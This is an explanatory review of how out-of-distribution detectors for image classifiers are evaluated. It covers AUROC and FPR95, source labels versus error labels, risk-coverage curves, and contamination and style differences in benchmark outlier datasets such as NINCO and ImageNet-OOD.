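# How out-of-distribution detectors are scored, and how realistic the tests are

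## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is usually tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to every picture, even one of something else, and the label alone does not show the user that anything is wrong. A detector is a component added to flag such inputs, so that the system around the classifier can stop, abstain or request help. Researchers call an input from the same source as the training data in-distribution (ID) and an input from a different source out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD inputs are also called novel inputs or outliers.

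*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on certain skin lesions that, once in a clinic, receives images of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all. The classifier's own confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide in such cases. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, had an average confidence of 91 percent in the digit it chose.

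### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a number for each input, the novelty score, and compares it with a threshold. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe a widely studied kind, the post-hoc detector, which computes the score from the activations of an already trained classifier (the numbers its layers produce on the way to an answer) without changing the classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the score of an input x as S(x) and the threshold as λ. The detector raises an alarm if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise lets the input through. A higher score therefore means a more novel input, although some papers use the opposite sign.

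The response to an alarm depends on the system. The simplest is to abstain, which Zhang and colleagues note is the response researchers often assume: the classifier makes no prediction on a flagged image, or the flag marks its prediction as unreliable. Hendrycks and Gimpel had in mind a diagnostic model that passes difficult cases to a person. For autonomous driving, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the system hand control to a human in an unknown scene. A robot with nobody nearby might instead switch to a fallback controller, a simpler program that does something safe, such as stopping. The consequences of these responses vary widely, as do those of detection errors. A needless alarm may take up a minute of a doctor's time or stop a car on a clear road, while a missed outlier lets through an answer that the training data cannot support.

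Lu and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from two related tasks. Selective classification lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low on in-distribution inputs, and misclassification detection looks for wrong answers on those inputs. Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch the classifier's mistakes on in-distribution inputs.

An input is either ID or OOD, and the detector either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector from 2017, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. One of their sources of outliers was SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. With the threshold set so that the detector flagged 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, it missed 50.92 percent of the SVHN images. For the full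 test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images, these rates give the following counts (approximate for SVHN).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID input (CIFAR-10 photograph) | False alarm: 500 | Correct pass: 9,500 | 10,000 |
| OOD input (SVHN house number) | Correct alarm: 12,777 | Miss: 13,255 | 26,032 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, here 500 out of 10,000. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag, here 13,255 out of 26,032. Each rate uses only one row of the table. Lowering the threshold moves inputs from "not flagged" to "flagged" in both rows, so reducing misses generally increases false alarms.

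### The standard test

Most published evaluations use a pair of datasets, treating one (such as CIFAR-10) as in-distribution and the other (such as SVHN) as out-of-distribution.

1. Train a classifier on the ID dataset. CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a small and standard image network, for 100 passes through them, and it then labels about 95 percent of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly.
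2. Pick a second dataset whose categories do not overlap with those of the first. House numbers are neither airplanes nor birds, so SVHN qualifies. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its size as 73,257 training and 26,032 test images; this test needs only the latter.
3. Score the held-out images of both datasets. In the simplest detector, the softmax baseline, the classifier turns its raw outputs into ten probabilities that add up to one, and the detector takes the largest. One minus that probability serves as the novelty score: an image that the classifier labels "truck" with probability 0.99 scores 0.01, and one that it labels "truck" with probability 0.55 scores 0.45.
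4. Compare the two piles of scores and report AUROC and FPR95.
5. Repeat with other outlier datasets, and preferably with several separately trained classifiers, and average.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50 percent and perfect ranking scores 100. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95 percent. If a paper counts ID inputs as positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs mistaken for ID; if it counts OOD inputs as positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs mistaken for OOD.

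AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 92.40 percent and an FPR95 of 60.39 percent. The detector therefore scores a random house number as more novel than a random CIFAR-10 photograph more than nine times in ten, but holding one error rate to 5 percent raises the other to about 60 percent. ODIN, in the table above, had an AUROC of 89.90 percent on the same pair but missed half the house numbers.

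The test also needs no human judgement about individual images, because the dataset an image came from determines whether the detector should flag it. This makes the test easy to run and repeat, which is probably a large part of why it spread. It also means that the test measures how well a detector distinguishes two datasets. The result is evidence of how well the detector recognises novel inputs only to the extent that the second dataset represents the novel inputs a system will encounter.

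### Where the protocol came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel established the usual form of the test in 2016. They had noticed that softmax probabilities are generally too high but tend to be lower for outliers than for correctly classified inputs, which is enough to rank one against the other. They chose AUROC because plain accuracy misleads when one class is much more common than the other, and because any single threshold fixes a particular trade-off between the two kinds of error. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 95 percent against SUN, a collection of scene photographs, and a classifier of handwritten digits reached 85 percent against typeface characters. They also tested text and speech. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper prose reached 80 percent on tweets but 61 percent on weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. This was an early sign that the choice of outliers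 can affect the score as much as the choice of detector.

A year later, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which adds two steps to the softmax baseline. The first divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, typically 1,000, before turning them into probabilities. The second changes every pixel by a tiny amount to raise the largest probability. This tends to raise the probability more for ID images than for outliers, which increases the difference between their scores. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and crops from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as outliers, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7 to 4.3 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and raised AUROC from 95.3 to 99.1 percent. However, Liang, Li and Srikant had chosen the temperature and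 the size of the pixel change using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset in the test.

Results like these soon left little room for improvement. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, complained that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99 percent, where a gain from 99.2 to 99.4 means little. They also found that some authors reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and that papers prepared images differently for the same benchmark. To address these problems, they built a shared codebase with nine benchmarks and 35 methods. Zhang and colleagues tabulated the test settings of more than 100 conference papers and found no consistent choice of outlier data. Their version 1.5 of OpenOOD, released a year after the original, specifies the outlier sets for each ID dataset and keeps outliers for tuning separate from outliers for testing. It also reports averages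 over three training runs on all but the largest benchmark.

OpenOOD sorts outlier datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes but belong to none of them, such as CIFAR-100's bottles and apples for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far-OOD inputs differ clearly from the training classes in both content and low-level appearance. For CIFAR-10, the far-OOD datasets contain handwritten digits, textures, scenes and the house numbers of SVHN.

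Under these common conditions, ODIN lost its advantage. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC for ODIN of 82.87 percent on near-OOD data and 87.96 percent on far-OOD data, against 88.03 and 90.73 percent for the plain softmax baseline. The retest shows that a detector can lead the baseline by 30 points in miss rate on one pair and trail it in another test, so the early numbers are best read as history rather than as estimates of what these detectors achieve. It does not show that the original figures were wrong, because the network, the outliers and the tuning data all differed from those of 2017.

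The protocol is still in use, for example in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026), which evaluates on the OpenOOD collections. But the focus has shifted to larger datasets. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the most popular large-scale benchmarks now use the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a dataset with a thousand classes, as the ID reference. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) applies the near and far grouping to two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444, and adds a third group of extreme outliers. Its experiments include a new parameter search for each benchmark, because most detectors were developed on CIFAR and ImageNet photographs.

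### What the test leaves open for a deployed system

A good score on a dataset pair does not settle which inputs matter to someone installing a detector, or what should count as novel. In an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, ODIN missed 4.30 percent of Tiny ImageNet images, 11.40 percent of images from the scene collection LSUN, and 50.92 percent of house numbers, with its threshold at the same 5 percent false-alarm rate each time. OpenOOD groups Tiny ImageNet as near, so the house numbers should have been easier to detect. Lee and Kang point out that an installed detector meets outliers from a source that nobody fitted it on, and such scattered results give little basis for guessing its miss rate there. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurred photograph of a dog is still a dog and should pass, and they criticise PyTorch-OOD, another software library for such tests, for a setup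 that rewards detectors for flagging such images.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't help choose one. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, but when a paper counts outliers as positive, that threshold depends on the scores of the test outliers and changes with the outlier dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a working system has to use one threshold, chosen before anyone knows which outliers it will encounter.

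The last is how often outliers occur. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN example, 72 percent of the images are outliers, and about 96 percent of ODIN's alarms are correct (12,777 out of 13,277). Both figures depend on the sizes of the two public datasets. In a clinic or on a road, outliers may be one input in a thousand, and the same detector, with the same false-alarm and miss rates, would raise mostly false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes occur at very different rates.

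## Deciding which inputs the detector should flag

Before choosing data or metrics, an evaluator has to decide which alarms count as correct. The standard test labels each input by its source, in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD), and counts an alarm as correct if the input came from the OOD dataset. The alternative is to label each input by whether the classifier gets it right, and to count an alarm as correct if the classifier gets it wrong. This choice doesn't change the detector's scores, but it can greatly change its measured quality.

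### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the second rule formally. Let Ω(x) be the true answer for an input x, and f(x) the answer that a trained network f gives. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Out-of-model-scope detection is the task of flagging exactly the inputs outside D_f. The ideal OOD detector instead flags every input outside D_ID, the set of all ID inputs. Retraining the network changes D_f, because the new network makes different mistakes, while D_ID depends only on the data.

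Some ID inputs lie outside the model scope because the network misclassifies them, and some OOD inputs lie inside it, such as a truck in fog that the network still labels "truck". No OOD inputs lie inside the scope when the outliers all belong to new classes, since a network with no "frog" output cannot label a frog correctly.

In a hypothetical test of 100 photographs, 80 are ordinary and 20 show the same kinds of object in fog. The evaluator counts the foggy photographs as OOD. The classifier gets 14 of the 100 wrong.

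| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, classifier right | 72 | 3 | 69 |
| ID, classifier wrong | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| OOD, classifier right | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| OOD, classifier wrong | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 78 |

Under the source label, this is a good detector. It flags 18 of the 20 foggy photographs (a 10 percent miss rate) and 4 of the 80 ordinary ones (a 5 percent false-alarm rate). Under the error label, it flags only 6 of the 14 mistakes (a 57 percent miss rate) and 16 of the 86 correct answers (a 19 percent false-alarm rate). Even a perfect OOD detector, which flagged all 20 foggy photographs and nothing else, would catch only 6 mistakes.

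The disagreement shrinks if the 20 outliers show new classes instead. The classifier then mislabels all of them, which brings its mistakes to 28, and the same 22 alarms catch 19 of these. The detector still misses the other 9 (32 percent), nearly all of which are ordinary photographs.

### Scoring detectors on errors

Guérin and colleagues measured how far a perfect OOD detector would fall short on real datasets. Such a detector is easy to simulate from labels for each image's source. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data and paired each with nine outlier sets: three datasets of new classes, three alterations of the test images (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make the network fail. Using two networks for each pair gave 54 scenarios.

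On new classes, the perfect OOD detector's median recall for errors (the share of the classifier's mistakes that it flagged) was below 0.93, and every mistake it missed was on an ID image. Recall was even lower on the altered and attacked images, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

The 0.93 partly reflects the ratio of new-class images to ID images in the test. A classifier with 95 percent accuracy makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 ID images. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, the classifier gets all of those wrong too, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 mistakes, or 95 percent. If the test adds only 1,000, the detector catches 1,000 of 1,500, or 67 percent. As outliers become rarer, a larger share of the mistakes are misclassified ID images, which an OOD detector isn't supposed to catch.

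The label also affected which of six real detectors looked best. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal features of the training data and flags any input whose features fall outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for outliers. For the five detectors that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall), so the comparison shows these detectors at their best rather than as they would be set up in practice.

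Someone who wants a detector to flag the classifier's errors may also want to fit it only on training images the classifier gets right. A ResNet-34 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and it makes little sense to teach an error detector that those 127 are safe. With a simple version of Outside-the-Box, leaving out the misclassified images raised average recall for errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and precision stayed at 0.68.

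Guérin and colleagues also object that the source label is ambiguous for gradual changes. The same ResNet-34 labelled 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of two, 55.2 percent at three and 37.9 percent at four. An evaluator who uses the source label has to decide at which factor an image becomes an outlier, and the data don't determine the answer. The error label needs no such cut-off, but it does need a correct class for each image, and at the highest brightness it is debatable whether some pictures still show a dog. Mislabelled test images also make the error label unreliable.

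### Risk and coverage

A detector can be scored on how well it flags a classifier's mistakes by computing AUROC with those mistakes in place of the outliers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that this score can rise when a detector makes the classifier worse. Some detectors alter the classifier, for example by adding a term to its training objective, and each altered classifier makes its own set of mistakes. If the alteration adds mistakes that are easy to spot, they can raise the AUROC.

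Their remedy is the risk-coverage curve, taken from research on selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system keeps at a given threshold, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. In the 100-photograph example, coverage is 78 percent and risk is 8 out of 78, or 10.3 percent, compared with 14 percent without a detector. An ideal error detector would reach zero risk at 86 percent coverage.

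The curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it, AURC, is in effect the average risk. Suppose a detector ranks five inputs from least to most novel, and the classifier gets them right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Keeping the first one, two, three, four and five inputs gives risks of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, which average 0.20. (The exact formula interpolates between these points.) A perfect ranking, with both mistakes last, gives 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.40, which average 0.13. Even a perfect ranking scores above zero here because AURC also counts the classifier's mistakes, which stops a detector from gaining by making the classifier worse.

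Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from four research communities on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue scans. They tested ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet. It compares the softmax baseline with the Mahalanobis detector, a leading OOD method at the time, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

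| Test | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as new classes | 208 | 185 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The OOD method performs best only when the outliers are new classes. More generally, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong, because the usual OOD protocol rewards a detector for accepting those images, and if they were counted as errors instead, the test would no longer measure only the detection of new classes.

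### What a classifier's scores can measure

These results are from 2022, and later work has mostly sharpened the disagreement. Guérin and colleagues criticise the use of the source label as a stand-in for errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the detectors. They argue that training a classifier only on ID classes does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else, so scores derived from it are poorly suited to predicting the source label.

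Li and colleagues divide the common detectors into two families. Feature-based detectors, such as Mahalanobis, measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as outliers. Because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Logit-based detectors, such as the softmax baseline, measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. When the in-distribution test images were photographs of this kind, the AUROC against a set of images from new classes fell to about 0.6.

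Detection improves slowly as models get larger. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, although no real detector has access to the OOD images in advance. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was more than 5 percent on the hardest pair. They call this error irreducible, which seems slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate some of the remaining images. The best existing detector also performed much worse than this classifier.

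Flagging a photograph with several objects is a false alarm under the source label, but it may be useful under the error label because the classifier is more likely to pick the wrong object. Whether a behaviour is a defect can therefore depend on the choice of label. However, a network that confidently labels a dog "truck" produces a miss under both.

Training a classifier to detect new classes can also make it less accurate on altered images of known classes. In a test by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers, improved detection on most new-class benchmarks but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10 percent. They argue that for mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, many users would rather have a correct answer than an alarm.

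A related dispute concerns epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the answers. Researchers often judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well those estimates detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues object that unlimited ID data would reduce this uncertainty to zero, but OOD inputs would still exist. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues derive the ideal score for each purpose. Here T(x) is the classifier's expected loss on input x, A(x) is the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer, and the difference, E(x) = T(x) − A(x), is called regret.

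- To minimise errors among the answers it keeps, a system should reject inputs with high T(x).
- To minimise avoidable errors, it should reject inputs with high E(x).
- To detect outliers, it should flag inputs with a high ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of outliers at x divided by the density of ID inputs. For any given false-alarm rate, no other score catches more outliers.

The last ratio does not involve the classifier or its loss. Suppose half of people call a blurred ID photograph a cat and half call it a dog. Every classifier is wrong about it half the time, so T and A are both 0.5 and the regret is zero. If the classifier labels a sharp ID photograph of a truck "ship", T is 1, A is 0 and the regret is 1. A detector of errors should flag the truck first and the blurred photograph next. A detector of regret should flag only the truck. An ideal OOD detector would have no reason to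 flag either, because both photographs are ID.

Paplhám and colleagues then ranked 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and so allows an estimate of A(x). They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The ranking by regret correlated with the ranking by errors at 0.96, but with the ranking by OOD detection at only 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones. Regret and OOD detection agreed more in other settings: they correlated at 0.64 and 0.47 on a dataset of faces with age estimates, and other loss functions raised the CIFAR-10H figures to between 0.22 and 0.53. The comparison changes the inputs as well as the label, because the regret figures come from ID images and the OOD test needs outliers. It still gives little support for choosing an error detector by its OOD score.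 Paplhám and colleagues ask researchers to name the decision that a score is meant to support.

### Reasons to keep the source label

The error label requires a correct answer for every test input, and often nobody has one. For this reason, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls the model scope a purely theoretical definition. Regret is even harder to obtain because it takes many human labels per input. The source label needs no extra annotation and stays the same when the model is retrained.

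An operator may also want an alarm as a precaution when the network answers correctly in conditions that its training data never covered, because the right answer may be luck. An experiment by Dario and colleagues shows the drawback of such alarms. They trained a network to find the runway in simulated landing images and compared two monitors. The novelty monitor checked whether four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, fell within their range in training. The error monitor looked for unusual internal features in the network. The researchers scored both monitors against the network's errors and expressed the results as shares of all images.

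| Test images | Network wrong | Novelty monitor: errors caught / right answers rejected | Error monitor: errors caught / right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

On ordinary images the error monitor is clearly better, catching about as many errors as the novelty monitor with less than half the needless rejections. On noisy images it misses most errors, while the novelty monitor catches all of them by rejecting practically every image. Under the source label, the novelty monitor's result is near-perfect at both noise levels. Under the error label, rejecting nearly everything is sensible when the noise is heavy, but when it is slight, the monitor rejects many images needlessly, because the network was still right two times in three.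 Dario and colleagues accept these needless rejections because they expect such corruption to be rare.

They also use a third label, which asks whether an input falls within the operating conditions that the designers specified, here a range of positions and angles for the approaching aircraft. This can be checked using other sensors. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set met the specification, and they removed the rest. Had they kept those images, whether an input came from the same source as the training data would have been a poor guide to whether it was within the intended use.

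### Matching the label to the use

The label should depend on what the alarm is for and whether anyone can establish the right answers. If the alarm discards an answer or sends it to a person for checking, and the test inputs have reliable answers, evaluators should score the detector on the classifier's errors and report the risk-coverage curve. If the alarm is meant to keep a system out of conditions in which nobody has checked it, or if right answers are unavailable, they should use the source label and write down beforehand which changes count as novel. Where the data allow, they should record both labels for every test input, as in the four rows of the first table, so that readers can compute either set of rates from the counts.

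One system may need both kinds of label. When the skin-lesion model in a clinic sees a condition outside its training classes, it has no correct output to give, so the evaluator should use the source label and report errors on familiar conditions separately. If the clinic buys a new camera, the model may still diagnose correctly, so the evaluator should instead label each input by whether the diagnosis is wrong.

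## Choosing test data that resembles the novelty expected in use

To test detectors on novel inputs, researchers have mostly reused a few familiar datasets. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87 percent and SVHN in 57 percent. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that methods developed on CIFAR may not carry over to ImageNet, which has far more classes.

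### Three common faults

Typical outlier datasets often have ID content in images labelled OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) distinguish two forms of this contamination in *In or Out?*. In categorical contamination, a whole class of the outlier dataset matches an ID class under another name. For example, the scene dataset Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has a class "hay". In incidental contamination, the class is not an ID class, but some of its images also show an ID object. Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, has a class "striped", and many of its photographs show zebras, an ImageNet-1k class.

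A second fault is a difference in style or collection between the outliers and the familiar images. If the outliers come from another website or camera, a detector can separate the two datasets by their look without detecting that the objects are new. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich to show how strongly detectors react to appearance. ViM, a detector that combines a classifier's raw outputs with its internal features, rated the photograph as more familiar than 99 percent of a large set of outliers. After a modest zoom, the figure fell to 61.6 percent, although the classifier was still 98 percent confident in the correct label.

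Outliers can also be so unlike the training data that they hardly test a detector. Recalcati and colleagues tried six detectors on a classifier trained on Places365, which covers 365 kinds of scene. The AUROCs ranged from 94.8 to 99.8 percent when the outliers were house numbers from SVHN, but the highest was 71.3 percent when they were photographs of objects from ImageNet.

### What contamination does to the scores

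Suppose a test uses 1,000 images labelled OOD, of which 200 actually show ID objects. A perfect detector gives each of the 800 true outliers a higher novelty score than any ID image, and scores the other 200 like other ID images. With the threshold set at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it flags all 800 outliers and 10 of the 200 ID images. The remaining 190 count as misses, so the detector appears to miss 19 percent of the outliers.

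ID images mislabeled as OOD also lower AUROC. Suppose they make up 20% of the OOD test set, and a detector scores every true outlier above every ID image. A randomly chosen "OOD" image then scores above a random ID image every time if it is a true outlier, and half the time if it is ID, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

For a contaminated share c and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the general formulas are:

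measured miss rate = (1 − c) × true miss rate + 0.95c

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + 0.5c

Contamination also makes differences between detectors look smaller. With c = 0.2, true miss rates of 10 and 20 percent are measured as 27 and 35 percent, so a detector that misses half as many inputs as another appears to miss only about a quarter fewer.

The formulas apply only if a detector accepts the contaminated images as readily as ordinary ID images. A detector built on a weak classifier may not, because the ID object is often small or in the background. If the second detector, whose true miss rate is 20 percent, fails to recognise the ID objects in half of the 200 contaminated images and flags those images, its measured miss rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 percent. That is slightly better than the 27 percent measured for the other detector, whose true miss rate is half as high.

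Bitterwolf and colleagues found real cases of this. One outlier photograph showed a flying fox (a bat) with oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1k class. A strong network, a vision transformer, recognised the oranges with enough confidence to let the image through, which counted as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 was credited with a correct alarm because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

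### NINCO and the contamination of older test sets

To measure the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1k, leaving out unclear cases. The table lists seven of these sets. The middle columns give the results of the formulas above for a perfect detector. The last column gives the lowest miss rate on each set, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, among the 21 detectors that *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested on a large network called EVA02-L.

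| Outlier set | ID images found | Perfect detector: apparent miss rate | Perfect detector: apparent AUROC | Lowest miss rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 0.70 | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 0.72 | 40.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 0.79 | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 0.87 | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 0.90 | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 0.98 | 5.8% |
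| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 0.99 | 1.2% |

On most of these sets, a real detector scored better than a perfect one supposedly could, probably because real detectors flag many of the contaminated images. On Places, a miss rate of 25.3 percent is possible only if the detector flagged more than half of the images with ID content. Those were false alarms by the definition of the task, but the test counted them as successes. A published score on such a set therefore mixes true detections with false alarms, and knowing the contaminated share is not enough to calculate the true miss rate.

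The alternative is to remove the contaminated images. When Bitterwolf and colleagues did so for a vision transformer, the miss rate on Species fell by 25.6 points for the softmax baseline and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The two detectors kept the same ranking, but the gap between them grew by about 7 points on each set. For one strong detector, more than 85 percent of the apparent misses on Species contained an ID object.

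Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a new outlier set, NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They took 64 classes, 35 of them from Species and the rest from food photographs, other collections and the web. They read definitions and species descriptions to rule out any class that could fall under an ImageNet-1k name. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet-1k has a class "orangutan", even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They then looked at every image themselves, with a network's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the thousand ID classes, and discarded any image that showed, or might have shown, an ID object. This left 5,879 images.

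NINCO's labels also show which outliers are hard to detect. The detector with the lowest average miss rate, Mahalanobis on a vision transformer, missed 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals, which the network classified as sea lions, and 84 percent of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

### ImageNet-OOD and differences in style

Yang and colleagues accept that NINCO contains no ID objects, but object that its images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might separate them by image style. They built their own set, ImageNet-OOD, from ImageNet-21k, the parent collection from which ImageNet-1k takes its thousand classes. The images in both collections were gathered by the same procedure.

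This choice makes overlapping classes more likely. ImageNet names its classes after entries in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Yang and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1k classes and every broader or narrower term, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class ice cream. They also removed everything under "organism", where the tree is unreliable. For example, it does not connect "herbivore" to cattle, even though the "herbivore" pictures include cattle. That left 5,074 classes, and they kept only those that people could tell apart from the nearest ID classes by eye. They rejected "viola" because it looks like "violin", and "aqualung" because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver. The manual work took about 26 hours and produced 31,807 images in 637 classes.

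Yang and colleagues identify contaminated classes in older test sets. For example, ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is an ID class. Unlike Bitterwolf and colleagues, they did not measure the share of contaminated images. For their main result, which concerns style, they tested detectors on 13 networks and averaged the AUROCs, first with OpenImage-O as the outliers and then with ImageNet-OOD.

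| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-Logit (the largest raw output, before softmax) | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B (trims the activations of a late layer) | 90.1% | 79.5% |

ASH-B beats the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but scores slightly below it on ImageNet-OOD. Contamination cannot explain the lost lead, because OpenImage-O was one of the cleanest sets in the NINCO survey and contamination usually shrinks leads. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to image style. ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, ASH-B tends to flag images that contain text, and OpenImage-O has more images that differ from ImageNet in such ways than ImageNet-OOD does. The two sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals, so some of the change may come from content.

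Another experiment supports the explanation from style. Yang and colleagues ran detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class, so the detectors should score at chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Instead, they reliably rated heavily blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD they stayed near 0.5. An evaluator can run this check on any pair of datasets with little computation. A score far from 0.5 on an untrained network means that the two sets differ in basic appearance. A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they look alike, because a trained network may pick up differences that a random one does not.

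Detectors that are sensitive to style can flag images that the classifier gets right. When Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 75 percent of ImageNet-OOD, ViM also flagged 22.2 percent of the correctly classified ordinary ImageNet photographs and 85.3 percent of the correctly classified photographs with artificial corruption. The softmax baseline flagged 18 and 53.6 percent, respectively.

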